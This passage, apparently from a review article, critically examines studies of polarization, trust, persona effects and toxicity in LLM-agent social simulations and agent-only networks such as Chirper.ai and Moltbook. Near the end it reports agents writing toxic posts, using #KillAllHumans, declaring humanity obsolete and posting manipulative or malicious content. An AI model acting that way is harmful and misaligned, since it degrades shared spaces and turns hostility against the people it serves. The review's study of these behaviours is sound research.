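where $f_k$ is the share of agents with opinion $k$. The starting population scores 0.8 and the maximum is 2. Like the conviction score used by El and colleagues, it doesn't show whether the agents are on the same side.

When an agent's same-camp contacts were more extreme than the agent was, it became more extreme by an average of 0.72 steps on party support, 0.23 on gun control and 0.52 on abortion. As in Ohagi's experiment, simple averaging could produce this result.

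There is even less evidence for backfire. Only 7.4% to 10.2% of interactions were with opponents. Agents sometimes became more extreme after these interactions, but six of the nine groups analyzed contained only 22 to 65 cases. According to the paper's first version, only 0.82% to 2.12% of agents showed a backfire effect. Agents also read all their messages before updating their opinions, so a message from someone other than an opponent may have caused the change.

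### Trying to reduce the split

Piao and colleagues tested five interventions on a population that had already divided over party support. Each ran from round 35 to round 40.

| Intervention | Fall in polarization score (0 to 2) | Fall in same-camp share of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents meet random partners | 0.04 | 20 points |
| Agents receive messages only from moderate opponents | 0.02 | 48 points (to zero) |
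| The prompt encourages agents to talk to people with diverse opinions | under 0.01 | 1 point |
| The prompt tells agents to be open to diverse opinions | 0.15 | 3 points |
| An influential agent sends everyone neutral messages | 0.11 | 4 points |

The prompt for openness reduced polarization by 11.8%, equivalent to 15 of every 100 agents moving one step toward neutral. The neutral influencer reduced it by 8.8%. Changing the network had a much smaller effect, even when agents heard from no one in their own camp. Random partners moderated only the right-leaning agents, so part of that small effect may come from the model's leaning.

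Encouraging agents to seek out different views had almost no effect because their networks had nearly stopped changing. By then, most of the contacts they could keep were allies.

The two successful interventions came close to building in the result. As agents were choosing an opinion, the openness prompt told them that they did not have confirmation bias. The influencer could add as many as two neutral messages per round for agents that had started with about four contacts.

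A less direct approach did worse. In a separate test on abortion, Piao and colleagues told agents about a made-up study linking open-mindedness to income, IQ and a successful marriage. When asked to explain the link, 95% of the agents wrote a theory supporting it, but polarization fell by only about 1%, which was not statistically significant. When agents read about the study and then heard only from opponents, polarization fell significantly, and by more than it did without the study.

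The statistical tests make the five results look more certain than they are. They treat six successive rounds of the same population as six independent observations, although each round starts from the opinions of the previous one. The main comparison also covers only one issue, and it runs for too few rounds to show whether the effects would last.

### Did the camps form unprompted?

Piao and colleagues describe the polarization as spontaneous. No prompt in the main runs told agents to become more extreme or to prefer their allies. The split also appeared with 2,000 agents, with several starting networks, and in a population that began 80% neutral with no one at either extreme. The procedure doesn't divide agents on every topic, though. When the topic was whether the Earth is flat, all the agents rejected the idea within ten rounds.

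But the prompts pushed agents toward taking sides. Agents wrote first to persuade themselves and then to persuade others. On party support, the neutral option was to "not have a tendency", yet the update prompt included the question "Have you been persuaded to decide your tendency", which a neutral agent could easily read as a request to choose. Piao and colleagues did not report a run in which agents only shared their views, or one in which agents reconsidered alone, so it is unclear how much of the neutral group's decline was due to interaction.

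More recent evidence suggests that an extra instruction to persuade may matter less than one would expect. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 two-agent debates about the cause of climate change. One agent had an assigned position and, in half the debates, an instruction to manipulate and persuade the other agent. The instruction had no consistent effect. But the agent argued for its assigned position even without the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show what agents would do if no one asked them to argue.

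The choice of models mattered much more. On a scale from 0 to 6, the gap between the two agents narrowed by 1.26 points when both ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. When one ran on Luna and the other on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the gap widened by 0.70 or 0.83 points, depending on which model had which role. The experiments by Piao and colleagues mostly used one model at a time, so they may not predict what happens in a mixed population.

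Piao and colleagues also relied on the agents' own reports and did not separately measure what the agents' messages expressed. Siahkamari and colleagues compared agents' self-ratings with a second score based on whether the agents accepted or rejected arguments during the debate. The two matched in only about a third of turns and differed by roughly 1.4 points on average. An agent that labels itself "moderate left" may therefore argue for a different position.

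The main runs used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old and prone to confusions like the one about liberals and personal responsibility. GPT-4o, Llama-3, ChatGLM and DeepSeek-V3 also produced polarization, so the whole result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one model. The effect could still be weaker in current models, which may keep track of their assigned opinions better.

The comparison with people is also weak. Piao and colleagues report that the agents' final opinions differed from those in human data by 0.21 on average, while the human datasets differed from one another by 0.45. But the left-leaning share in the human datasets ranged from 31% to 69%, so many different simulated populations would resemble at least one of them.

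### How distrust can reverse persuasion

Agents in this simulation could avoid their opponents. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) instead study a population in which all agents keep meeting one another but learn whom to trust. In their model, backfire occurs because an agent that expects another to be wrong treats that agent's opinion as evidence for the opposite.

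The agents in this model are simple mathematical learners, not language models. A list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$ represents an issue, and an agent's weights $\mathbf{w}$ determine its opinion, which is "yes" if $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is positive and "no" if it is negative. The agent also keeps a distrust score $\mu$ for every other agent. When a sender states an opinion $\sigma=+1$ or $-1$, the receiver calculates

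$$h_w=\frac{\sigma\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\gamma_C},\qquad h_\mu=\frac{\mu}{\gamma_V}.$$

The first number is positive if the receiver agrees with the message, and the second is positive if the receiver distrusts the sender. The divisors $\gamma_C$ and $\gamma_V$ are larger when the receiver is less certain of its own weights and of its distrust score.

The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns these numbers into probabilities. Let $p=\Phi(h_w)$ be the receiver's estimate that the message is right, and $q=\Phi(h_\mu)$ its estimate that the sender says the opposite of the truth. The probability of hearing this message is then

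$$Z=p(1-q)+(1-p)q ,$$

because either the message is right and the sender reliable, or the message is wrong and the sender misleading. The receiver adjusts its weights and its distrust score to make the message less surprising:

$$\mathbf{w}\leftarrow\mathbf{w}+\frac{F_w}{\gamma_C}\,\sigma\,C\mathbf{x},\qquad F_w=(1-2q)\,\frac{g(h_w)}{Z},$$

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\frac{F_\mu}{\gamma_V}\,V,\qquad F_\mu=(1-2p)\,\frac{g(h_\mu)}{Z}.$$

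Here $C$ and $V$ describe the receiver's uncertainty about its weights and about the sender, and both usually shrink with experience. The function $g$ is the normal bell curve, which is always positive.

The signs therefore depend only on $1-2q$ and $1-2p$. If the receiver thinks the sender is misleading more than half the time, $1-2q$ is negative and the receiver moves away from the message. If it thinks the message is probably right, $1-2p$ is negative and its distrust of the sender falls. Its distrust rises if it thinks the message is probably wrong.

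For example, suppose a receiver gives a message a 31% chance of being right ($h_w=-0.5$). To keep the arithmetic simple, let $C$ be the identity matrix, $V=1$ and $\mathbf{x}$ have length 1. The effect depends on who sent the message:

- *A trusted sender*, with a 16% chance of being misleading ($h_\mu=-1$), gives $F_w=0.65$. The receiver's estimate that the message is right rises to about 43%. Its estimate that the sender is misleading also rises, to about 20%.
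- *A distrusted sender*, with an 84% chance of being misleading ($h_\mu=+1$), gives $F_w=-0.38$. The estimate that the message is right falls to about 24%, and the estimate that the sender is misleading rises to about 86%.

The same words can move a receiver toward the sender's view if it trusts the sender, or away from that view if it doesn't. Disagreement increases distrust in both cases, so if a trusted sender keeps disagreeing, the receiver can eventually start moving away from that sender's view.

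In the model, a message backfires only when the receiver expects the sender to be wrong more often than right. If the receiver thinks the sender is right as often as wrong, then $q=0.5$ and $F_w=0$, so the message doesn't change its opinion. People who distrust a politician may ignore what the politician says, in which case the message would not backfire.

### Testing the rule on a language model

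Caticha and colleagues tested whether a language model changes its opinions and trust in the same way when it reads new text. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, at a low reasoning setting.

The opinion test used invented historical archives. In one, the model had to decide which of two canal locks had opened first. It saw six records, some favoring each lock, and was told how many of 20 earlier questions an analyst had answered correctly. The researchers then added records until the model reversed its answer, both with and without a statement from the analyst. The difference measured how far the statement had moved the model's opinion. In 94.7% of 550 measurements, the opinion moved in the direction the formula predicted.

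In the trust test, the model first gave its opinion on a mild topic, such as whether a good education must include difficulty. It then read some earlier statements by another agent and estimated the chance that the agent's judgment was sound. After reading one more statement from the agent, which strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's opinion, it gave a new estimate. Trust moved in the predicted direction in 86.0% of 712 measurements.

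The size of the changes also followed the formula fairly well, with correlations of 0.90 for opinion and 0.85 for trust. But the opinion test gave the model an analyst's track record. Betting against an analyst who has been wrong 20 times out of 20 is sound reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about political hostility. The trust test is closer to a real dispute because the prompt never said whether the other agent was reliable. Agents didn't interact repeatedly in either test, so the results don't show that language models would push one another into camps this way.

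Some evidence suggests that language model agents seldom reach the necessary level of distrust. Backfire was rare in the simulation by Piao and colleagues, and only one of the four main models that El and colleagues tested clearly moved away from its unfriendly neighbors on political statements.

### Four collective states

The simple learners do polarize. Caticha and colleagues simulated eight populations of 400 agents with random initial opinions and trust. After each agent had heard from every other agent about 500 times, each population had split into two camps. Agents agreed with and trusted members of their own camp, and disagreed with and distrusted members of the other. Chance differences at the start grew because agreement and trust reinforced each other.

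The researchers then gave each agent one of two arbitrary labels, A or B, that had nothing to do with the issues. Some agents were biased and perceived more agreement than there was when a message came from someone with their own label, and less when it came from the other group. Four collective states appeared, depending on how strong and how common the bias was:

- *Polarization without discrimination.* With little or no bias, two camps form that have nothing to do with the labels.
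- *Discrimination with opposed opinions.* If enough agents favor their own label, the labels become the camps. Agents trust their own group, distrust the other and hold opposing opinions.
- *Discrimination without opposed opinions.* If the bias is strong but many agents lack it, trust follows the labels while opinions don't. In one case, this state persisted when the researchers ran the simulation 2,000 times longer.
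- *Favoring the other group.* If the bias is reversed and common, agents tend to distrust their own group and trust the other. Two members of group A may then distrust each other while both trust the same member of B. These relations are inconsistent, so stable camps can't form.

In a further simulation, many agents overestimated how much they agreed with everyone, regardless of label. Trust spread and the population reached consensus. Language models inclined to agree may behave similarly, which would fit the consensus seen on fixed networks, but this connection is speculative.

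Testing one agent could reveal how biased it is, but not which of these states a population would reach, because that also depends on how many agents share the bias. Studies of actual language models also suggest that individual tests can miss group effects. Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction could magnify a model's bias, create a new one or overturn the preferences models had individually. These effects depended on group size but did not grow in proportion to it.

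## A simulated social media platform and six attempts to repair it

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a small platform that, like real ones, had a feed that determined which posts users saw and a repost button that carried posts to new readers. The agents sorted themselves into partisan groups. Larooij and Törnberg tried six changes to make the platform less divided, but none did much to mix the groups. A later study that Törnberg co-wrote suggests that much of this division came from a few sentences in the agents' personas.

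### How the platform works

The platform had 500 agents with personas based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. In the main runs, every agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen agent either wrote a post about a news headline or reposted something from its feed. The feed had ten posts, five from accounts the agent followed and five popular ones from accounts it didn't. After reposting, the agent saw the author's biography and follower count and decided whether to follow the author.

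Larooij and Törnberg measured who followed and reposted whom, but not whether opinions changed or messages became more hostile. "Polarization" here therefore means only that the two parties have few ties to each other.

They summarized those ties with the *E-I index*. If $E$ is the number of ties between groups and $I$ the number within groups, the index is

$$\frac{E-I}{E+I}.$$

The measure ranges from −1, when every tie stays within a group, to +1, when every tie crosses between groups. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means about 92% of ties were within a group.

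To measure how unequally attention was distributed, they used the *Gini coefficient*,

$$G=\frac{1}{2N^2\bar{x}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|x_i-x_j| ,$$

where $x_i$ is the number of followers of agent $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average. It is 0 when everyone has the same number and close to 1 when one agent has nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. A tenth of the posts received 90% of all reposts. Some of this inequality is unavoidable, because there was only about one repost per post. Handing out the reposts at random would already give a coefficient of about 0.5.

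Agents with more partisan personas received slightly more attention. Partisanship had a correlation of 0.11 with followers and 0.09 with reposts. Both correlations are weak (the first accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower counts), and in one of the five runs they were close to zero.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute all three patterns to a feedback loop. Agents discover new accounts through reposts, so partisan choices about what to repost determine who gains followers, and those followers determine what spreads next. They conclude that the problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm, but the ordinary version of the platform doesn't quite show this because it filled half of each feed with popular posts.

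### The six changes

| Version of the platform | Followers of the most-followed agent | Reposts of the most-reposted post | How often agents chose to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 203 | 243 | 73.6% |
| Chronological feed | 56 | 57 | 69.5% |
| Popular posts demoted | 132 | 121 | 74.2% |
| Opposing posts boosted | 188 | 181 | 77.1% |
| Bridging posts boosted | 168 | 180 | 64.3% |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | 169 | 81.5% |
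| Biographies hidden | 192 | 200 | 68.5% |

The *chronological feed* replaced the five popular posts with recent ones. This spread attention much more evenly, lowering the Gini coefficient to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts. But agents still followed their own side, and the link between partisanship and attention became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is bland. This version is the better test of their claim about algorithms because it removed popularity ranking, which eliminated much of the inequality but not the segregation.

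*Demoting popular posts* also reduced inequality, though by less, and had no measurable effect on segregation. *Boosting opposing posts*, with the largest boost for the most distant authors, showed agents more from the other side, but they kept engaging with their own side and almost nothing changed.

The *bridging feed* favored posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning on Perspective API, an automated text-scoring tool. It was the only change that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and attention. It also produced the largest fall in segregation, but the share of ties between groups only rose from about 8% to 13% (an E-I index of −0.84 to −0.74). One of the five ordinary runs had also ended at −0.74. The bridging feed made attention slightly more unequal, because a small set of high-scoring posts received most of it.

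*Hiding follower and repost counts* made agents more willing to repost and follow, but the network's structure stayed about the same. *Hiding biographies* had little effect.

### Offering a post and imposing it

Opposing views had a much larger effect in another simulation. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, rebuilt an echo-chamber experiment by Chenxi Wang and colleagues. The agents had fixed positions in a network. On each simulated day, an agent received the opinions of selected neighbors, summarized them, added the summary to its long-term memory and updated its belief.

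The variance of agents' beliefs started at about 2.13. It rose to 2.72 when agents read neighbors with similar beliefs and to 2.43 when they read random neighbors, but fell to 1.80 when they read neighbors with opposing beliefs. Even so, reading opposing views didn't leave neighborhoods more mixed than reading similar ones. By the end, the correlation between agents' beliefs and their neighbors' beliefs was about the same in both cases, at 0.41 with opposing views and 0.38 with similar ones.

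Both experiments used GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference. A better explanation is that only one of them let agents ignore opposing views. On Larooij and Törnberg's platform, an opposing post was one of ten, and an agent could repost something else. In the rebuilt experiment, agents had to process the opposing opinions and then state a belief. The experiments on fixed networks found that language model agents often move toward what they read, but this tendency has little effect if the agent ignores the message.

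The two results are also compatible, because they concern different outcomes. An agent on Larooij and Törnberg's platform might have softened its views and still followed only allies, but they didn't ask agents whether their views had changed. A direct comparison would require putting opposing posts in a feed, where agents could ignore them, and then asking the agents for their beliefs. Sarangi and colleagues built a version in which agents could post, repost, reply and like, and polarization rose there too. But they tested exposure to opposing views only in the version where agents received opinions directly.

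Imposing opposing views on people could also backfire, as it did with the Republicans in the experiment by Bail and colleagues.

### Does toxicity rise within a thread?

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated the technology section of Voat, a Reddit-like site with a largely far-right user base. They ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the runs with 30 separate periods of real Voat activity. They used an uncensored model, Dolphin Mistral 24B, because ordinary models tend to be polite. Each persona was given a right-of-center political leaning and a toxicity level, "moderately" for 5% of agents and some form of "no" for the rest.

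Messages deeper in a thread were slightly more toxic, with a correlation of 0.122 between depth and toxicity. Arguments could have been escalating, or comments could simply be more toxic than the posts that open a thread. To find out, the researchers shuffled the depths at random. Escalation should have made the real correlation higher than the shuffled ones, but it fell within the range that contained 95% of them, 0.121 to 0.127 (p = 0.896). The difference between opening posts and comments therefore explained the whole pattern.

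However, escalation had little chance to appear in this simulation. Threads averaged only 2.5 messages, agents had no memory of past disputes, and they saw at most three earlier messages when they opened a thread. The result provides little evidence about long arguments between agents that remember each other.

The agents were also often rude in their opening posts, whereas people on Voat mostly opened with something neutral and were abusive in the replies. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the agents' opening posts averaged 0.116, compared with 0.031 on Voat, while their comments averaged 0.161, compared with about 0.197. The personas seem to be a large part of the reason. In a smaller test, neutral personas reduced average toxicity by 46.7%, but removing only the political leanings made little difference.

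### A few sentences in the persona

Personas also matter a great deal on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, ran simulations on it with several versions of the same personas. The full version turned strong survey answers into statements of love or hate. For instance, if a respondent had rated Donald Trump at 10 or below on the 100-point feeling thermometer, the persona included a statement that the agent hated him. The researchers removed these statements first, then the agent's party, then its vote in 2020. The most reduced personas still included the agent's ideology (such as "slightly liberal") and the problems it considered most important.

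With full personas, the network was almost completely segregated. Removing the partisan statements brought the share of ties between parties close to the levels found on the real Twitter. Those levels came from two networks, one of US legislators, in which 21.5% of ties crossed party lines, and one of people who followed politicians. Neither network represents ordinary users, and no version of the personas matched every real-world measure.

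Removing the statements only from the public biographies had little effect. The large change came from removing them from the agents' private instructions as well. Hiding biographies may have failed in the original study because agents' own instructions affected their choices more than what they could learn about other agents did.

The agents were also polarized before they interacted, strongly preferring their own party on a questionnaire from Michailidis and colleagues. The researchers suggest that this comes from turning surveys into personas. A survey records what people think of a party even if they rarely think about it, and the persona turns that answer into an instruction that is present in every decision. Adding hobbies and other non-political details to the personas did not reduce the effect.

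These results weaken the original explanation for segregation. Reposting and following may still reinforce each other, but an agent told in its prompt that it hates the other party has a reason to avoid that party from the first step.

### Auditing simulated societies

Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, looked for problems of this kind across the field. They propose six requirements for simulations that make claims about human behavior:

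- *Profile:* agents differ from one another.
- *Interaction:* agents respond to what other agents do, not to statistics supplied by the researcher.
- *Memory:* agents retain what has happened to them.
- *Minimal control:* prompts don't steer agents toward the expected result.
- *Unawareness:* agents can't tell what the experiment is testing.
- *Realism:* researchers compare the results with data from people.

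Of 576 studies, 91.1% broke at least one requirement and only 14 met all six. Studies of polarization and echo chambers nearly always had real interaction and memory, but of those that could be scored, only 46.4% met the requirement for minimal control, and the same share met the requirement for unawareness.

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five published experiments with these problems fixed. In one, about the spread of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents were supposed to form friendships that fit a well-known theory, in which the enemy of one's enemy is a friend. In the original version, agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out from conversation who liked whom, the share of groups that fit the theory fell from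 61% to 34%.

One of the five findings held up. A few agents still collected a large share of the friendships even when agents couldn't see how many friends the others had. Larooij and Törnberg similarly found that hiding follower counts left attention about as unequal as before.

The audit also has weaknesses. It used language models to identify prompts that were too controlling, and their agreement with human reviewers was only moderate (0.49 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models tended to flag ordinary personality descriptions, which the human reviewers accepted. The principles also don't apply to research that describes how a group of models behaves without claiming that people behave the same way. Even in that research, though, instructing agents to show confirmation bias is a problem if the question is whether they become biased on their own.

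### Small changes with large effects

Even a simulation that follows these rules can depend on details that seem unimportant. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this with a small echo-chamber model in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026). For 15 rounds, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation could post, repost, reply or do nothing. They saw posts only from their neighbors in a fixed network. Because the agents' views never changed, the model can show who interacts with whom but not whether opinions move apart.

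A modest increase in the homophily of the starting network raised the share of interactions between agents with the same stance from 46% to 54%. An echo chamber was present whether the best-connected positions went to supporters of regulation, opponents or a mixture, though its strength varied, with same-stance shares between 69% and 76%. Showing agents ten posts instead of five slightly strengthened the echo chamber.

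Ye and colleagues don't regard the effect of the starting network as a flaw. Real echo chambers should also depend on who knows whom, so this effect only limits where a conclusion applies. A result that depends on how the researcher formats the prompt is more troubling.

The team's October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found exactly that. When the agents ran on GPT-5.2, rewriting their personas from bullet points into prose changed the assortativity of the interactions by 0.194, compared with at most 0.145 from the changes to the starting network in May. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same rewriting changed it by only 0.002. In a cooperation game between two GPT-5.2 agents, changing the persona format reduced cooperation from 98% to 23%.

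The two audits gave different results on some points, even for the same model. In May, feed size mattered and an agent's chance of being active in a given round did not. In October, it was the other way around. One audit is therefore not enough to establish which details a researcher can safely ignore.

Sarangi and colleagues found similar sensitivity in their echo-chamber experiment. In the version with posts and replies, agents changed their minds more than twice as much at each step and ended up less polarized when the researchers stopped reminding them of their previous beliefs. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, agents' beliefs no longer lined up with their neighbors' at all.

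### The model or the persona?

When agents run on different models, the attention an agent receives can depend more on its model than on its persona. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) took personas from accounts on Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents, and rotated them among five models across runs.

Posts by agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received the most comments, and posts by agents running on Mistral's Magistral-Small received the fewest. In matched runs, the same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post with the first model and 8.9 with the second. The choice of language model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post when two models shared the network, 15.6% with three and 31.7% with four. The share explained by persona fell from 8.6% to 7.0% and then 5.6%.

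Roytburg and Ippolito take this to mean that the influence of the model grows as more models join the network. But part of the increase may come from which models were included, since every four-model run had both the most and the least popular model, while most two-model runs did not.

Roytburg and Ippolito's result may be compatible with the finding by Michailidis and colleagues that personas were decisive. In each simulation Michailidis and colleagues ran, all the agents used the same model, and their personas described members of opposing parties. Roytburg and Ippolito counted comments regardless of who wrote them. A persona may determine which side an agent prefers, while the model's writing style determines how many replies the agent gets.

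### How defenders answer

Larooij and Törnberg defend their platform as a minimal model, meant to show that a few simple mechanisms are enough to produce familiar problems. They never claimed it was a realistic copy of Twitter. The same broad patterns appeared when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with a Llama model and with DeepSeek-R1. They describe their results as a starting point for research, and their review of the field is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

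This is a reasonable defense of the claim that such a platform *can* become segregated without popularity ranking, but it is less convincing for the six interventions. Larooij and Törnberg treat their results as upper bounds because they made each change more extreme than a real company would. The results are upper bounds only if people are no more responsive than the agents. An intervention that fails with agents whose prompts tell them to hate the other party could still work on people who rarely think about politics.

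A better defense is to compare a simulated intervention with the same kind of intervention on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation in which 13,835 agents saw real posts from X along with extra news. The researchers tried adding news posts, moving news higher in the feed and attaching celebrity endorsements. All three increased engagement with news, and moving it higher worked best. Adding news posts had an effect in the same direction as in a similar study on people, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This supports using agents to screen ideas about news exposure, but the comparison did not cover partisan segregation or hostility.

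## Social networks whose only members are agents

Thousands of people have released agents onto two live social networks, Chirper.ai and Moltbook, where the agents post and reply to one another with little supervision. On both sites, toxic replies appear more often under toxic posts, but there is only weak evidence that agents provoke one another. Moltbook's agents rarely answer each other more than once, so few exchanges last long enough to escalate. The clearest retaliation occurred in a simulated town where agents could physically attack one another.

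### Who followed whom on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai opened in 2023 and works much like X, except that all its users are agents. A person writes a "backstory" describing the agent's personality. The agent then chooses its own actions from a menu that includes posting, searching, replying and following, and it keeps a memory of what it has done. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 32,000 of these agents and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024.

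The agents tended to follow accounts that posted similar content (homophily). An agent's posts were 1.91 times as similar in meaning to those of accounts it followed as to those of other accounts. Hashemi and Macy measured this similarity around the time of following, so the agents were already alike before they could influence each other much.

Agents also became more alike after they connected, with their similarity rising about sixfold in a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents without backstories, so similar backstories can't be the whole explanation. Hashemi and Macy see this as a sign of social influence, but they don't compare it with the trend among agents that never connected. Posts across the site also became easier for a detector to recognize as machine-written, so all the agents may have been drifting toward a common style.

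An agent's backstory only modestly predicted its politics. A program that predicted whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative was right 63% of the time from the backstory alone and 68% when it also had the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbors, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement could be due to neighbors influencing the agent or to homophily, the tendency of similar agents to connect.

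### Toxic agents without toxic cliques

About 31% of the agents wrote at least one toxic post, defined as one scoring above 0.5 on Perspective API. Most of the toxic material came from many moderately toxic agents rather than a few extreme ones.

These agents showed little tendency to connect with others of similar toxicity. When agents were grouped by whether they had written at least one toxic post, assortativity was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. When Hashemi and Macy raised the threshold to four toxic posts, assortativity rose to 0.100 among the agents and to 0.200 and 0.228 in the human networks.

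Toxic posts also didn't reliably attract more engagement. Among agents that wrote them, 80% received slightly more engagement on their other posts, while the remaining 20% received far more on their toxic ones.

Agents on the site often targeted humanity, but only 91 used the hashtag #KillAllHumans, compared with 1,833 for #AIRights. Hashemi and Macy scored each agent's average attitude toward humans from −1 to +1 and found clusters at both ends, which they interpret as polarization. But an agent with a single positive or negative post about humans gets a score of +1 or −1, and Hashemi and Macy mention no minimum number of posts for this measure.

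### Why the political measures disagree

Hashemi and Macy had GPT-4o mini label posts as liberal, conservative or moderate. They examined the connections among 1,988 agents that repeatedly posted about politics and leaned clearly to one side. Two of their measures seem to contradict each other, since one makes the agents look much more divided than people and the other makes them look much less divided.

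| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization index | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Same-side connections, relative to the number expected | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Cross-side connections, relative to the number expected | 0.34 | 0.53 |

The polarization index measures how one-sided an agent's connections are. If $s_i$ is the share of liberals among the political accounts connected to agent $i$, the index is the average of

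$$p_i=2\left|s_i-\tfrac{1}{2}\right| .$$

The measure ranges from 0, when every agent has as many liberal as conservative connections, to 1, when each agent's connections all have the same leaning, whether or not the agent shares it. The network had 1,678 liberals and 310 conservatives, so choosing connections at random would produce a score of about 0.69.

Assortativity instead corrects for chance:

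$$r=\frac{w-e}{1-e} ,$$

where $w$ is the share of connections within a side and $e$ is the share that chance would produce, given how many connections each side has.

The last two rows of the table let us estimate both shares. From group sizes alone, about 74% of connections would fall within a side (0.84² + 0.16²). Multiplying that by the ratio of 1.23 gives about 91%. An assortativity of only 0.13 implies that chance would produce about 90%, which would happen if liberals accounted for roughly 95% of all connections. These are estimates from rounded figures, but they reconcile the measures. Nearly all connections were to liberals because liberals were more numerous and better connected, and a preference for one's own side added little.

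Hashemi and Macy conclude that the agents cluster less than people but are more polarized. It would be more accurate to call the network lopsided. The imbalance could come from the model's leaning or from the backstories people wrote. The human figures come from more than one earlier study, so they don't describe a single network that could serve as a benchmark.

Conservative posts were more toxic than liberal ones on average. This may be because models associate conservatism with anger or because people wrote angrier backstories for conservative agents, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

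### A reminder to consider other people

Hashemi and Macy also tested a way to discourage toxic posting. They asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. Half the agents first read a reminder to consider how the post could affect others' emotions. These agents were 43% less willing to share it.

Because the agents were split at random, this is the study's best evidence about cause and effect. However, the researchers recorded only what agents said they would do, and didn't check whether they then posted less toxic material. The reminder also hints at the answer the questioner wants, and models often follow such hints. A better test would add the reminder to the agents' normal instructions and then score their posts for several weeks.

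### Toxic posts and toxic replies

Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, examined whether reading toxic posts makes Chirper.ai's agents more toxic. They had records of about 75,000 agents, but the site doesn't document which posts it shows to whom, and the accounts an agent followed didn't reliably predict which posts it interacted with. They therefore counted an agent as exposed to a post only if the agent had commented on it. They labeled a post or comment toxic if an automated classifier placed it among the most toxic 10%.

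The more posts an agent had commented on, the more likely it was to have written at least one toxic reply. The probability rose faster with the number of toxic posts than with the number of non-toxic ones. The most extreme toxic posts had no significantly greater effect than the milder ones.

Coppolillo and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure makes toxic behavior more likely. But their definition of exposure makes some of the increase inevitable, because every exposure is also an opportunity to write a toxic comment. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of being toxic each time it comments, whatever it has read. The chance that it has written at least one toxic comment would still rise to 64% after 50 comments and 95% after 150.

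The same problem affects a prediction test in the study. A program used the number of toxic posts an agent had answered to predict, with 87% accuracy, whether the agent had ever written a toxic reply. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 61% of the time. But agents that comment a lot will answer more posts and write more replies of every kind, toxic or not. The number of toxic replies correlated almost as strongly with the number of non-toxic posts answered (0.745) as with the number of toxic ones (0.749).

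The difference between toxic and non-toxic posts is more informative because it suggests that agents partly match the tone of the posts they answer. But the difference could also arise if agents with aggressive backstories seek out aggressive posts. A language model read the backstories of the agents that wrote toxic replies and found no explicit instruction to be toxic in about 68% of them, although a backstory can encourage rudeness without such an instruction.

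The audit also distinguishes reactive agents, which are mostly toxic toward toxic posts, from spontaneous agents, which are toxic without provocation. The evidence is a correlation of −0.81 between the share of toxic posts that an agent answers with toxicity and the share of its toxic replies that go to non-toxic posts. But a toxic reply to a toxic post raises the first share and lowers the second, so the two would tend to move in opposite directions even if these types did not exist.

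Chirper.ai's agents are also old. Two models, Nous-Capybara and GPT-3.5, wrote more than 80% of the material in the audit.

### What agents post on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum resembling Reddit, opened on January 28, 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. By default, an OpenClaw agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or post.

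The site soon became notorious for posts in which agents founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. In the subset they classified, 27.6% of items were toxic, manipulative or malicious.

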